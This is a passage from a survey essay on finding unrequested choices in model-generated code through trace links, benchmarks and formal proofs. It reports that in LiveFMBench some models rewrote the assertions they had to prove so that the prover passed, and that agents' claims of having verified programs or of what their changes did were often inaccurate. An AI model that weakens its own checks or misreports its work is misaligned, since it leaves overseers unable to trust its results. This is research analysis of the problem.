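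Wu compared the models' lists with 676 annotated assumptions in 180 tasks. The best combination of models had an F1 score of 0.816. F1 is lower when a list omits assumptions or includes wrong ones, and a perfect score is 1. Under a stricter standard, where each entry had to identify the same decision as the annotation, the best score was 0.66. So the lists were far from complete, and the score doesn't account for assumptions that the annotations also missed. The tasks had only 3.8 annotated assumptions on average, which seems low for programs with many possible behaviours.

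A model's list can therefore help find some assumptions, but it can't establish that there are no others. Checking for residue starts from the program's behaviour instead, and trace links can show which code doesn't correspond to any requirement.

### The cost to the user

A longer list catches more assumptions but gives the user more to read. In an experiment by Ma and colleagues, asking a model for more candidate gaps made the list more likely to include the right one, but the model was no better at picking it out, so that task falls to the user. At Mitsui's median of seven points per function, someone responsible for 100 functions would have about 700 points to consider. Many of them might deserve attention, since a real specification can have several important gaps, but Mitsui measured only whether they concerned the planted gap.

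Throwaway programs can shorten the list by removing points that make no difference to the result. In Mitsui's experiments, 37% to 40% of the points that passed this check concerned the planted choice. *CONTRA* (2026) presents a similar filter for coding agents, which compares meanings and uses evidence from running code to keep only the questions whose answers would change the program. However, a change in behaviour may not matter to the user. For example, rewording an error message changes the program's behaviour, but the shop owner would probably rather not choose between the two wordings.

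The timing and grouping of questions matter too. *ClarEval* (2026), a benchmark for coding agents, found that agents are inefficient when they ask questions one at a time, and recommends training them to anticipate several needs before they interrupt the user. This fits the results of SWE-Clar, where agents did better when they asked before they started coding. But AssumptionMiner would have nothing to examine at that stage, because the code doesn't exist yet.

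Answering questions can take less effort than reading code. TiCoder's participants reported a lower mental load when they judged tests first (28 on a 100-point scale, compared with 45 for the plain list), and they took no longer. However, they had only two tests to judge per task, and each session lasted about 45 minutes. Neither Mitsui nor *CONTRA* measured how much work their methods would create for a developer over weeks or months.

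## Studies that trace output back to the specification

Once a program exists, a reviewer can look for undisclosed choices in it without asking the model to list them. The search for residue has four steps:

1. Split the specification into single requirements, and list any assumptions that someone has declared.
2. Split the output into pieces, such as functions, branches or lines.
3. Link each piece to a requirement or an assumption that explains it.
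4. Inspect what is left on both sides, meaning pieces with no link and requirements with no piece.

A leftover piece of code isn't always a fault. Every program needs some supporting code, such as code that reads a date from a form, and the reviewer can declare it as such. If the piece contains a policy, the owner has to accept it or have it removed, and a decision pin is one way to record that choice. Some leftovers have no apparent explanation, such as the 270 scripts in the signature study that ignored part of an altered grammar.

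### The refund program, piece by piece

The refund rule splits into three requirements. An order cancelled within 14 days gets a full refund (R1), day 14 counts as within the period (R2), and gift cards get store credit (R3). There is also one declared assumption, that refunds stop after day 14 (A1).

| Piece of the program | Link a reviewer might make | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Counts days from delivery | R1 | Linked, although R1 names no starting day |
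| Tests for fewer than 14 days | R1 and R2 | Linked, although it contradicts R2 |
| Refuses customers with three earlier refunds | None | Residue |
| Pays the full price | R1 | Linked correctly |
| Refuses late cancellations | A1 | Linked correctly |
| No piece | R3 | Omission |

The procedure catches the refusal of repeat customers and the missing gift card branch. It misses the wrong comparison and the starting day because both pieces have a plausible link, and it would miss the 30 days in the second program for the same reason. A link records which sentence a piece is about, but the piece can still get that sentence wrong. A stricter reviewer could find all three faults by checking whether each linked piece follows from the requirement, but this takes much longer than linking.

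The results also depend on how much code each link covers. If the whole program is one function and the reviewer links functions, a single link to R1 covers everything, including the refusal of repeat customers. Linking line by line exposes the refusal, but the reviewer must then also explain many lines of date handling and error messages. Most of the automated tools link whole files, which is too coarse for a program this small.

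### Older practice

Safety regulators wanted this kind of tracing long before models wrote code. Schlathölter (2026), in *ReqToCode*, lists DO-178C, the standard for aircraft software, among several that require developers to trace every requirement to its implementation and its tests. DO-178C also requires developers to work back from the code. They write tests from the requirements, measure which code the tests execute, and explain any code that the tests miss. They may find that a test or a requirement is missing. They must remove dead code, which no requirement explains and which can never run in service. They can keep code that is deliberately switched off in a particular aircraft if they show that it won't run by accident.

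This method would probably catch the refusal of repeat customers without anyone judging a link. A tester who works only from the refund rule has no reason to test a customer with three earlier refunds, so the branch that refuses them never runs and is flagged. The method would still miss the line that counts from delivery, because that line runs in every test.

*Software Reflexion Models* (Murphy, Notkin and Sullivan, 1995) compares source code with an engineer's sketch of it. The engineer draws boxes and arrows and specifies which parts of the source belong to which box. A tool then extracts the actual connections from the code and checks them against the sketch. A connection in both is a convergence, one only in the code is a divergence, and one only in the sketch is an absence.

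Suppose someone sketches the refund program as a box with arrows to orders, payments and gift cards. The calls to orders and payments are convergences because they match the sketch. A call to the customer's refund history is a divergence because the sketch has no arrow for it, and the missing call to gift cards is an absence. The comparison finds the same two faults as the residue procedure. It also misses the same faults, because the purchase date and the delivery date both come from the orders box.

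The method also limits how much work an engineer has to do. Murphy writes in *The Software Reflexion Model Technique* that an engineer can start with a coarse mapping, refine it only as far as the task requires, and cover only the relevant part of a system. The Software Practices Lab's *Reflexion Models* page reports that a developer at Microsoft used the method for an experimental restructuring of the Excel code. In a follow-up, *Extending and Managing Software Reflexion Models*, Murphy, Notkin and Sullivan (1997) describe design documents and code as drifting apart over time, and propose to exploit the drift rather than remove it. This approach is sensible for residue too, because a divergence may mean that the sketch is out of date.

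### Recovering links automatically

Few projects have complete links between their requirements and code files, and creating these links by hand is slow. Banerjee, Abualhaija and colleagues tested how well GPT-5, released by OpenAI in August 2025, can recover them in *Rethinking Requirement-to-Code Traceability Through Single-Agent and Multi-Agent Approaches* (November 2026). They used three Java projects with a total of 987 known true links: a tourism system, a medical records system called iTrust, and a system for controlling drones.

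Precision is the share of proposed links that are right, and recall is the share of true links that the method finds. The baseline retrieves the 20 files whose text most resembles a requirement and has the model judge each one. In the single-agent method, the model reads the whole project for each requirement. In the debate, one agent argues for links, another argues against them, and a third decides. These are the averages over the three projects:

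| Method | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Retrieval, then a judgement on each file | 43.6% | 42.3% |
| Single agent, cautious prompt | 43.5% | 50.4% |
| Single agent, told to prefer false links to missed ones | 17.8% | 80.9% |
| The same, then a critic and a reviser | 26.9% | 66.5% |
| Debate, cautious prompt | 35.8% | 60.2% |
| Debate, told to prefer false links to missed ones | 24.5% | 71.0% |

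Retrieval limits how many true links the model can find, because it never receives a file that the first step leaves out. On average, only 59.5% of the true links remained after that step.

Banerjee and colleagues favour high recall because a person can reject a false link more easily than find a missing one. On iTrust, the single agent with the broader prompt proposed 2,119 links, of which 245 were correct, and missed another 41 correct links. Reviewing the proposed links is a lot of work, but far less than checking all 29,606 possible pairs.

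This preference is less helpful for finding residue. A missed link wastes a reviewer's time by making legitimate code look unexplained, but a false link makes unexplained code look legitimate, so nobody looks at it again. The 2,119 links on iTrust come to about nine per file, so a file that served no requirement would probably have received a link anyway. The cautious prompt, which produced fewer than three links per file, might be better for finding additions, and the broader prompt for finding omissions. The study doesn't test this, because it scores individual links and not the files left without any.

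One use case lets a tourist leave feedback about a site. With the cautious prompt, the single agent found four of the use case's six files and added four wrong ones. One of the two files it missed has 281 lines, only 30 of which concern visits, so that mistake is easy to understand. Misleading comments can also cause errors. The tourism system's comments are partly a poor translation from Italian, and one reverses the meaning of an empty result. Such comments hardly affect retrieval as long as the right words appear, but Banerjee and colleagues found that a model reading for meaning relies on comments and file names. This is a concern for generated code because the model that makes the mistakes also writes the comments.

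### Links made while the code is written

*TraceDev* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) creates the links along with the code, using five agents. One rewrites the requirements in a standard form, and others design the system as diagrams, write the code and test it. The fifth maintains a graph linking requirements, design and code. A model matches each requirement to parts of the design, and a parser mechanically checks whether those parts appear in the code. If a link is missing, the responsible agent tries again, up to three times.

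On 125 use cases from two software systems, TraceDev with Gemini-2.5-Flash passed 54% of the tests for one system and 57% for the other. Two earlier multi-agent systems, ChatDev and MetaGPT, passed between 13% and 25%. With DeepSeek-V3.2, TraceDev passed 47% and 45%, and the other two passed between 16% and 20%. This comparison of whole systems can't separate the effect of the links from the effects of the diagrams and the repeated testing. A model with access to the reference programs wrote the tests, so they may enforce choices that aren't in the use cases.

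TraceDev checks for requirements with no design and parts of the design with no code, so it finds omissions but not additions. If the design agent added a class for customers' refund history that no requirement called for, and the coding agent implemented it, the check would find no missing link. TraceDev wrote 12 to 15 files per use case, while ChatDev and MetaGPT wrote about three to six. Chen, Zhang and colleagues take this as a sign of more complete programs, which the test results support, but more files also mean more places for unrequested behaviour.

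The links also start from the rewritten requirements rather than the originals. One original use case begins a step with "Check that username and password have length ≥ 5" without specifying who does the checking. The first agent rewrites such steps as full sentences with "the system" as the subject. That guess is reasonable here, but a wrong guess would not show up in the links, because later output would still trace perfectly to the rewritten requirement.

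Schlathölter's ReqToCode traces requirements to code without using a language model. A generator turns each requirement into a named element of the programming language, and developers mention that name in the code that implements the requirement. If someone deletes the requirement, the name first produces warnings and later disappears, after which any code that mentions it stops compiling. A report lists requirements that no code or test mentions, so the gift card sentence would appear there. The system can also compare dates to flag requirements that changed more recently than their code.

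Schlathölter acknowledges that this shows only that a reference exists, not that the code is right. The paper also makes the stronger claim that code without a valid reference fails to build, but the mechanism it describes doesn't ensure this. It rejects a reference to a requirement that no longer exists, but code with no reference at all compiles normally, and so would the code that refuses repeat customers. The paper reports no experiment, though Schlathölter uses the system to develop the tool itself.

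### Whether the model's own links are evidence

If the model had labelled the refusal of repeat customers with R1, ReqToCode would still build the program, and a reviewer looking for unlinked code would find none. Such a link is only the model's account of its own work. Banerjee and colleagues cite earlier research in which agents' descriptions of their changes did not always match the changes. In the class diagram study, DeepSeek-R1's quotations also often failed to support its decisions.

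A link from the model is still useful as a claim to check, because a reviewer can compare one sentence of the specification with one piece of code instead of searching the whole project. Schlathölter suggests giving that comparison to a language model, which could flag doubtful links for a person to examine. Code that the model leaves unlinked probably deserves attention first, because a model told to explain everything can nearly always find some sentence to cite.

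Better evidence than a second opinion would come from deleting the cited sentence from the specification, generating the program several more times, and seeing whether the code linked to it disappears. If the programs still refuse repeat customers without R1, then R1 didn't cause the refusal. The result would be harder to interpret for code that any sensible program contains.

### Comparing papers with their code

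A scientific paper that describes a method is a kind of specification, and many papers come with code. *SCICOQA* (Baumgärtner and Gurevych, 2026) collects 635 mismatches between papers and their code. Of these, 92 are real, taken from reports by people who had tried to use or reproduce the work, and GPT-5 created the other 543 by altering code. In one real case, the paper describes a neural network layer that scales and shifts its input by two learned amounts. The code first squeezes both amounts into the range from 0 to 1, which the paper doesn't mention.

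The classification closely matches the two sides of the residue procedure. A "code omission" is a step in the paper that is missing from the code. A "paper omission" is an important component of the code that is missing from the paper, which makes it residue. A "difference" is a conflict between the paper and the code. Baumgärtner and Gurevych excluded ordinary bugs, settings a user can change, and routine details such as a tiny number that prevents division by zero.

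Baumgärtner and Gurevych asked 22 models to list the mismatches between the paper and the code in each project. The best, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5 Mini, found 46.7% of the real ones. Both are older than the strongest models of December 2026, so the figure is probably out of date. The models were best at finding steps in the paper that were missing from the code, and worst at finding details in the code that the paper had omitted. This order of difficulty may hold for newer models too. Baumgärtner and Gurevych explain that everything in the paper should appear in the code, so a missing step stands out, while code always contains many details that a paper can properly leave out. A model looking for code that goes beyond the specification has to decide which details matter, with no sentence to compare them to.

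On 20 papers that the researchers knew well, 94% of the additional mismatches reported by Gemini 2.5 Pro and 86% of those reported by GPT-5 were real. But these two models and a smaller open model each found only 41% to 56% of all the known mismatches in those papers. A model reporting no mismatches is therefore only weak evidence that the code is faithful.

Even the 46.7% seems to overstate how well the models compare code with a specification in front of them. Given only the code, without the paper, the leading models still found about half as many real mismatches as before. Some projects summarise the paper in their documentation, and the models may have remembered some papers from training. Neither source would help a model check code against a shop owner's private rule.

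In *Read the Paper, Write the Code*, Kohler, Zollikofer and colleagues (2026) had agents write new code from a description of a paper's methods instead of inspecting the old code. The study used 48 papers in economics and political science whose results other researchers had already reproduced. A model extracted each description, leaving out the results, and agents then had to fill in the paper's empty tables using the description and the original data.

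The best combination, GPT-5.4 with agent software called OpenCode, got the sign of the estimated effects right 91% of the time, compared with 68% for always guessing "positive". More than 80% of its estimates were within 1.96 standard errors of the published value, the usual margin for a 95% confidence interval. Both figures exclude estimates the agent failed to produce.

For tables that came out badly, another agent traced each divergence from the original code through the paper and the extracted description to the new code. It labelled a break between stages "contradicts" if the two conflicted and "omission" if the later stage left out something the earlier one specified, and it used a third label for unclear cases. The most common source of divergences was papers that didn't fully or correctly describe their own code, followed by mistakes by the agents.

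One paper left out which number stood for the Democratic Party in its data. Claude Code assumed it was 100, while OpenCode with GPT-5.4 correctly assumed it was 200. Neither agent flagged its assumption, but only the wrong one produced a divergence to trace. Kohler and colleagues point out that better agents seem to be less affected by vague papers because they guess correctly more often.

The labels for who was at fault are unreliable, and finding a divergence seems to be much easier than establishing its source. People who checked 53 divergences confirmed 49 as meaningful but agreed with the stated source in only 33 of those 49. Two annotators agreed on the source in 13 of 27 cases. Replacing GPT-5.4 with Claude Opus 4.6 as the judge raised the share attributed to agents from 33% to 45%. In one table, several agents had replaced the same statistical procedure with something simpler. The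 judge labeled Claude Code's substitution as contradicting its instructions but attributed much the same substitution by several other agents to the paper's omissions.

### Amazon's Automated Reasoning checks

Amazon Web Services (AWS) sells a system, Automated Reasoning checks, that reports some of its own residue. The system compares a chatbot's answers with a company's written rules, such as a returns policy. AWS's *Automated Reasoning checks concepts* describes how the system translates the company's document into logical rules, and each question and answer into logical statements. A solver then determines whether the statements agree with the rules.

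For the first translation, AWS produces a "fidelity report" that closely resembles the residue procedure. It splits the document into single statements and links every rule and variable to the statements that support it. One score measures how much of the document the rules cover, and another measures how accurately they represent it. If the gift card sentence had no rule, the first score should fall. A reader could still miss the choice of starting day without reading the variable's description closely, because a variable called "days since delivery" would have a plausible link to "within 14 days".

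The system reports some problems with the second translation. Several models translate the same text, and if too few agree, the result is "translation ambiguous", with up to two competing readings and up to two scenarios that show how they differ. Each scenario is much like the input in a decision pin. If an answer is right under some conditions and wrong under others, the result is "satisfiable", with an example of each. A chatbot's promise of a refund could get this result if the chatbot hadn't established when the customer cancelled. AWS's *What are Automated Reasoning checks in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails?* presents this result as a way to highlight unstated assumptions.

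The system also lists any relevant text that it couldn't turn into logic. AWS gives the example "I can submit my homework late because I have a fake doctor's note". If the rules have no variable for whether a note is genuine, the check may find this statement valid, because the word "fake" isn't passed to the solver. The phrase will probably appear in the list of untranslated text, which AWS advises customers to treat as a warning, but a program that checks only the verdict would miss it.

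AWS's *Automated Reasoning checks is now available in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails* (2025) advertises "up to 99% accuracy" at detecting correct responses. This best-case figure doesn't show how often the list of untranslated text is complete. The documentation states that the mathematical guarantee covers only the solver's step. Models do the translation, and if they all read "14 days" as days since delivery, the system reports full confidence even if that reading is wrong.

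### Describing the output afresh

In back-translation, someone who hasn't seen the specification, or a model in a fresh session, describes what the output does, and a reviewer compares the description with the original. This method doesn't use links. A good description of the refund program would be: "Customers who cancel fewer than 14 days after delivery get their money back, unless they have had three earlier refunds." A reviewer comparing this with the rule can see that "fewer than", "after delivery" and the refusal of repeat customers don't match it, and that gift cards are missing. The comparison exposes all four faults, including the two that linking misses.

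The description exposes the faults only because it is exact. If the model had written "customers who cancel within 14 days", the description would have been as vague as the rule and would have hidden two faults. Descriptions can also be wrong, as 13% were in Saha and colleagues' study of code translation.

*On the Viability of Requirements Generation From Code* (Korn, Bartel and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence on how accurate such descriptions are now. GPT-5.4-mini wrote requirements from the code of two applications, a student project for hiring drivers and the desktop version of the messaging program Mattermost. People judged that the code did not implement 7 of the 114 requirements (6%). Six of the seven came from the student project, perhaps because its code was less tidy.

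These results measure whether the statements are true of the code. Neither application had an original specification to compare, so the results don't show whether the statements would reveal a departure from one. They also don't show how much behaviour the model left out. The judges saw only the extracts that another agent had selected, so they could have wrongly accepted or rejected a statement. About a quarter of the requirements that were supposed to be well written had some flaw in their wording, most often several demands in one sentence or an unclear actor, and eight were ambiguous.

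The same experiment suggests that models are poor at describing what code lacks. Korn and colleagues also asked models for requirements that the code did not clearly implement, and got 41. Their published figures imply that the judges found 38 of these to be implemented. The 73.8% they report for this result is actually the recall of the "implemented" label. This is another reason to start from the rule when looking for omissions such as the missing gift card branch.

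## What tests and formal proofs can establish

A machine can check a test or a formal proof, whereas a reader has to judge a trace link. *AlgoVeri* (2026), a benchmark of programs with proofs, notes that a test might check that f(3) equals 5, while a formal specification describes the program's behaviour for all valid inputs. A passing test or a finished proof can establish that a program satisfies a particular statement, but not that the statement expresses what somebody meant.

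A model's inventions do little harm in the steps of a proof. Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, argues that a model may hallucinate nonsense while writing a proof because the proof checker, a small program that people have verified separately, will reject any invalid proof, and the model then has to try again. This protection does not extend to the statement being proved. *The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026) lists wrong specifications among the defects that no verification can catch, since verification only compares a program with its specification.

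### Specifying a sorting function

Suppose someone asks for a program that sorts a list of numbers, and a model formalises the request as "the output is in order", or out[i] ≤ out[j] for all positions i < j. A program that ignores its input and returns an empty list provably satisfies this specification, because an empty list contains no two numbers in the wrong order.

Adding requirements rules out the useless programs one by one. In this table, each row keeps the requirements of the rows above it:

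| Added requirement | A useless program that still qualifies | Its output for 3, 1, 3 |
|---|---|---|
| The output is in order | Return an empty list | (empty) |
| It is as long as the input | Return that many zeros | 0, 0, 0 |
| It contains the same values as the input, however often | List each value once, then repeat the smallest to reach the right length | 1, 1, 3 |
| It contains each value exactly as often as the input does | None | |

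The repaired statement is

out[i] ≤ out[j] for all i < j, and count(v, out) = count(v, in) for every value v.

Suppose the formal statement for a sorting program requires the output to contain the same items as the input, in ascending order. For plain numbers, only one list satisfies this statement, but the statement can still be wrong. If the user wanted the largest number first, every proof will succeed and the program will still sort the numbers the wrong way. If the items are customer orders sorted by date, the statement doesn't determine which of two orders from the same day comes first.

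### Vacuous and weakened statements

A statement is vacuous if it holds only because its conditions never arise. In a shop that has no negative prices, "every order with a negative price earns store credit" is true of any refund program. A statement is weakened if it follows from the intended one but doesn't imply it. For example, "the output is in order" follows from the full definition of sorting but doesn't imply the rest of it. A program can satisfy a vacuous or weakened statement without doing what it was meant to do. A statement that is too strong is less dangerous, because the proof usually fails and someone has to find out why.

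Xu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *LiveFMBench*, caught models changing the statement they had to prove. They gave 15 open-weight models C programs that contained assertions, which are claims about the values a program holds at a certain line. The models had to add the annotations that a prover needs to establish those claims. In one program, the assertion required every element of an array to be 0. A model replaced it with this:

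`a[i] == (i >> 16 > 250 ? 1 : 0)`

The new version allows an element to be 1 if its position i, divided by 65,536 and rounded down, is more than 250. The prover accepted this version, and Xu and colleagues describe the model as cheating.

The example is less clear-cut than that, because the array has fewer than 100,000 elements, so the division never gives more than 1 and the two assertions agree on every element. The model avoided proving that i never gets large enough to matter, which was the only step that needed proof. If a programmer later raised the limit to 20 million, the original assertion would fail, as it should, while the rewritten one would presumably still pass.

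To detect such changes, Xu and colleagues compared each program's structure before and after and checked that every original assertion remained. The share of altered outputs ranged from 9% (Qwen3-235B with reasoning, on older programs) to 73% (Qwen3-32B without reasoning, on newer ones). Excluding the altered outputs lowered the measured success rate by about a fifth. The alteration rates overstate how often models tampered with the assertions themselves, because many alterations weakened nothing. In one, the model turned a variable into a named constant.

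This kind of weakening is easy to prevent when the assertion exists beforehand, because software can compare the two versions. If a model also writes the formal statement from an English request, there is no earlier version to compare it with.

### Tests that require less than the specification, or more

A test suite also specifies what a program must do, and a loose one can accept almost any program. *Implementing the Spec Growth Engine* (2026) describes a number-guessing game, built by a coding agent, that passed all 46 of its tests. A later check against the task description found no evidence that the secret number varied. A game with the same secret number every time would have passed. *TestJack* (2026) assumes that a benchmark's tests check only part of what the task requires, and examines whether each program's pass can be trusted. It counts as requirements both what the task states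 and what follows from the task together with the project's documentation.

Automated tools that run a program on large numbers of inputs have the same limitation, because they mostly look for crashes. Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) is about faults in which software breaks the implicit rules of how it should work. These faults rarely cause a failure that such tools detect. The company's researchers tried four ways of finding them with language models, and the simplest worked best.

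Tests can also require behavior that the specification never mentions. *Relic* (2026) distinguishes hiding a test from hiding a requirement. If a specification requires support for all valid JSON files, a tester may fairly use one that the programmer has never seen. If it requires support for JSON and CSV, and the tests also require YAML, the tests contain an unpublished requirement. They also contain one if the specification only requires an error log and a test accepts only one exact wording.

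Tests that require details missing from the specification can make a model look worse than it is. Suppose a test looks for the results in a file that the specification never names. If the model's program saves them in a different but sensible file, the model has at worst made a silent assumption, but it is scored as having failed to write working code.

Evaluators should compare the tests with the specification before blaming the model for a failure. *Spec-Test Coverage Gap* (2026) looks for what it calls overspecified tests in benchmarks modelled on SWE-bench, a collection of real software issues. *SpecGuard* (2026) formalises a task's description and its tests, connects the two and tries to prove that they conflict. It detected the conflict in 1,301 of 2,094 runs (62%). In half of the other 793 runs it had only partly connected the description and tests, and in 153 it reached the wrong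 verdict.

Benchmark designers can also screen tasks in advance. For *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (2026), three models from different developers read each specification alongside its hidden tests, and a specification entered the benchmark only if all three judged that a competent engineer could pass the tests by working from it. The 4,404 specifications that met this standard include 575 that no agent had solved in blind attempts. The models' agreement is limited evidence that the specifications are sufficient, because both the writers and the reviewers had seen the tests. They could have considered a detail obvious when no ordinary reader would guess it, a limit that the study discloses.

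*GameLogicBench* (2026) has a stricter rule, which requires task writers to find independent evidence, in the specification or the project's code, for every constant and rule on which a test depends. If there is none, the writer must change the specification or the test. A separate agent lists ambiguous passages, but the task writer resolves them.

### Whether agents use these methods well

*How well do agents use test/verification techniques?* (Luu, September 2026) examines whether telling an agent to test or prove its work makes its software more reliable. Luu compared 26 versions of a prompt asking for an implementation of Zstd, a compression format. One version gave only the task. Others named a method, such as test-driven development (writing tests before code), or a tool, such as Lean, a language for statements and proofs that a computer can check. One just added "Make no mistakes".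 GPT-5.6 Sol worked on each version 80 times at each of two effort levels, and Luu counted how often its program passed every hidden test.

No version stood out, and the plain task did well above average. At the higher effort level, prompts for random and property-based testing did slightly better than prompts for formal methods. (Property-based tests check a general rule, such as "the output is in order", on many generated inputs.)

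Luu's explanation is that the agents used the methods badly. When told to use formal methods, they mostly proved irrelevant properties. When testing a feature that handles four streams of data, an agent would supply four identical streams, so a program that mixed them up would pass. Mitsui's experiments had a similar problem with test suites that never reached the open choice. Results were similar for IMAP, an email protocol, in 40 runs per version. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about what an expert could achieve with Lean, but it suggests that an agent's report of having "verified" a program gives little assurance until somebody reads which properties it proved.

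Ding (2026), in *Executable but Wrong*, tested a more tightly controlled use of formal checks. Ding's system, StruSpec, works with Strudel, a language for writing music as code. It turns a request's explicit requirements for tempo, timing grid, pitch range and number of notes into a formal contract. It then runs the program and reports whether the music meets each requirement, violates it, or can't be judged against it. In one example, the request is for a drum beat on every quarter of a cycle. The program runs but plays each beat an eighth of a cycle late, which a casual listener might not notice.

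Of 4,000 generated programs, 81.03% compiled and 15.98% satisfied the whole contract. Some that compiled were outside the part of the language that StruSpec can check, but even among the 2,561 it could run and check fully, only 639 (25%) satisfied the whole contract.

The contract was useful for repairs. On 600 failed programs, Ding compared a general message that something was wrong with a precise one that identified the broken promise, the moment in the music when it was broken and the code responsible. The precise message raised the repair rate by 10.8 percentage points for GLM-5.2 and 14.8 for DeepSeek V4 Pro. Of 192 new requests from experts, only 67 produced a failure of the relevant kind. On these requests, GLM-5.2 made 17 repairs with the precise message and none with the general one, while DeepSeek made 12 and 1.

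Showing the model the contract before it wrote any code had the opposite effect. The share of programs that were right on the first attempt fell from 23.17% to 18.67% with a contract known to be correct, and to 17.54% with one that software had extracted from the request. Ding's explanation is that the request already contained the same promises, so the contract only gave the model a second text to translate, whereas a failed check produces new information. If so, the result doesn't count against recording decisions that the request leaves open. For example, a contract that names the starting day of the refund period would give the model information that the shop's rule lacks.

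### What Anthropic and Theorem proved

The largest recent use of proofs on existing software avoids most questions about what the code is meant to do. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reports on work with a company called Theorem, in which Claude proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) reports that the guarantee covers 239 small test programs that call the libraries. In a mathematical model of a RISC-V processor running Linux, each program exits normally on any input under 64 MB, without a crash, a memory error or a failed assertion.

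OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), a Russian news report, describes how software converted existing tests into formal specifications. The tests feed random data to a library to see whether it fails. After the conversion, Claude wrote about 180 million lines of proof for Rocq, a proof checker like Lean, and found and fixed hundreds of bugs in the process. One was a flaw in the library libexpat that could make it write past the end of its memory.

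The proofs extend "no crash on the inputs tried" to "no crash on any input of this size", which is a large gain. But a refund program with all five faults could have the same guarantee, and so could the sorting function that returns an empty list, unless the test program contained an assertion about the result. The guarantee also excludes parts of a library that the test programs never call. It is still valuable because practically nobody wants a memory error, so memory safety is one of the few properties where there is hardly any doubt about what was meant.

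OpenNET also mentions that, in the same project, Claude proved that the Linux kernel's version of zlib, a compression library, conforms to RFC 1950, the published standard for the format. This result comes closer to showing that code does what people intended, because they had already agreed on the behaviour and written it down in detail.

Even a proof of the right statement depends on the software that runs the program. In *Who watches the watchers*, kirancodes tested a different verified version of zlib with random inputs and found a memory error in Lean's runtime, the supporting software that Lean programs run on, which the proof hadn't covered.

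Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, respond to a post by Boris Cherny, who leads Claude Code at Anthropic. Cherny had Claude Opus 5.5 formalise the code of one of the company's products, mostly in Lean, which produced 16 proposed changes that fixed bugs. Tolmach and Klaus accept that the bugs were real but point out that finding them doesn't show that the remaining code is correct. They argue that as proofs become easier to produce, the difficulty shifts to choosing the specification, the model of the system and its assumptions. They write for a firm that sells this expertise, but the benchmarks below support their argument.

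### Code generated with proofs

Several benchmarks require models to write programs with proofs, but not all of them test translation from ordinary language. *P³* (2026) classifies them by what the model has to write. In CLEVER and VERINA, two Lean benchmarks, the model starts from a description in ordinary language and writes the formal specification, the code and the proof. The vericoding benchmark and AlgoVeri supply the specification, so the model writes the code and the proof. DafnyBench also supplies the code, so the model writes only the proof.

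When models are given the specification, their success depends heavily on the language. According to the newsletter *Can we secure AI with formal methods* (2025), models from 2025 solved 27% of vericoding tasks in Lean, 44% in Verus (a verifier for Rust programs) and 82% in Dafny, a language designed for automatic proof. Adding an English description hardly helped. *Automating Formal Verification with Agent-Guided Tree Search* (2026) reports that 25.4% of the tasks taken from VERINA were solved by at least one of nine models.

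VeriContest, a May 2026 benchmark of 946 Rust problems, scores each stage separately. *Solving VeriContest with a Lean-Backed Rust Verifier* (2026) reports that GPT-5.5 had the best results in the original evaluation. It wrote correct code from the description for 92.18% of problems, but produced a valid proof for only 13.95% when given a specification and working code.

Agents with more time and better tools do far better on CLEVER. When its creators first tested it, no method got more than one of the 161 problems right from start to finish, with a limit of ten minutes each. Sosso, Arora and Spitters (2026), in *Isomorphism Is Not Enough*, gave the problems to three agents that could search Lean's libraries and correct their proofs over many rounds:

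| Model | Specification is a valid reading | Specification proved equivalent to the reference | Code proved against a sound reference | Valid specification, code and proof |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 98.8% | 41.6% | 89.7% | 96.2% |
| GPT-5.4 | 93.2% | 37.3% | 92.3% | 90.4% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 87.0% | 28.6% | 67.9% | 75.2% |

The first two columns cover all 161 problems. The third covers the 78 with a sound reference specification, and the last covers the 157 that can be solved. Two of the four problems left out of the last column depend on unsolved problems in mathematics. All columns except the third show the best of several attempts, and Claude had an extra attempt at the specifications.

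As the first two columns show, Claude wrote a defensible specification for almost every problem but could prove fewer than half equivalent to the benchmark's own. When a proof failed, the cause was usually an error in the benchmark's specification and rarely a lack of skill on Claude's part.

### When the reference is wrong

Sosso and colleagues found arguably erroneous reference specifications in 80 of CLEVER's 161 problems. CLEVER's creators reviewed and accepted every finding. People wrote these references, so humans as well as models make mistakes when translating into formal language.

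Many of the errors were slips in Lean, and the most common was confusing "if" with "and". For example, the refund rule "If the customer cancels within 14 days, the shop refunds the order" has the form P → Q. Writing it as P ∧ Q would require every customer to cancel within 14 days and get a refund, which no program can ensure. Claude's own specifications had few such slips. Most of their errors were missing constraints, which leave the statement too weak.

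In another 13 problems, the reference was sound but the description also allowed other readings, and no model's specification matched the reference. The readings differed most often over inputs at the edge of what the description covers. Sosso and colleagues asked Claude for every reading that the description allowed in 105 problems, but only 15 of the 290 specifications it wrote matched the reference, so listing the readings did not replace asking somebody which one they meant.

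Trying to prove code correct exposed only about half of the flawed references. In many of the other cases, the agents wrote code that satisfied the flawed statement and proved that it did (34 times for Claude and 33 for GPT-5.4). This happened more often when the flaw weakened the statement, as one would expect from the sorting example.

The equivalence check has a loophole as well. For two specifications P and Q, CLEVER requires a proof that

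for all programs f: (P(f, x) for all x) ↔ (Q(f, x) for all x).

Suppose specification P requires both a refund and a refusal for a cancellation on day 3, and specification Q requires both on day 10. No program f can satisfy either, so P and Q are both false for every f and count as equivalent, even if they disagree about everything else. Claude proved two equivalences of this kind. Sosso and colleagues recommend comparing the specifications input by input, or requiring a working program for each one.

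These results are limited because the agents judged for themselves whether a specification was a valid reading, and the researchers systematically inspected only Claude's work. The agents mostly agreed on which references were flawed, but they often disagreed on whether a specification was wrong or just a different reading.

### Checking a formal statement against its source

The easiest way to check a specification is to run it on examples. For each problem, VeriContest includes correct input and output pairs, along with altered pairs that a correct specification must reject. The statement "the output is in order" would correctly accept the input 3, 1, 3 with the output 1, 3, 3, but it would also accept an empty output for the same input, which reveals the flaw. The examples must come from a trustworthy source, though, and they can miss a choice that none of them reaches. VERINA first has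 a model try to prove that the specification is neither too weak nor too strong, but Sosso and colleagues report that this is rarely conclusive, so VERINA mostly relies on tests.

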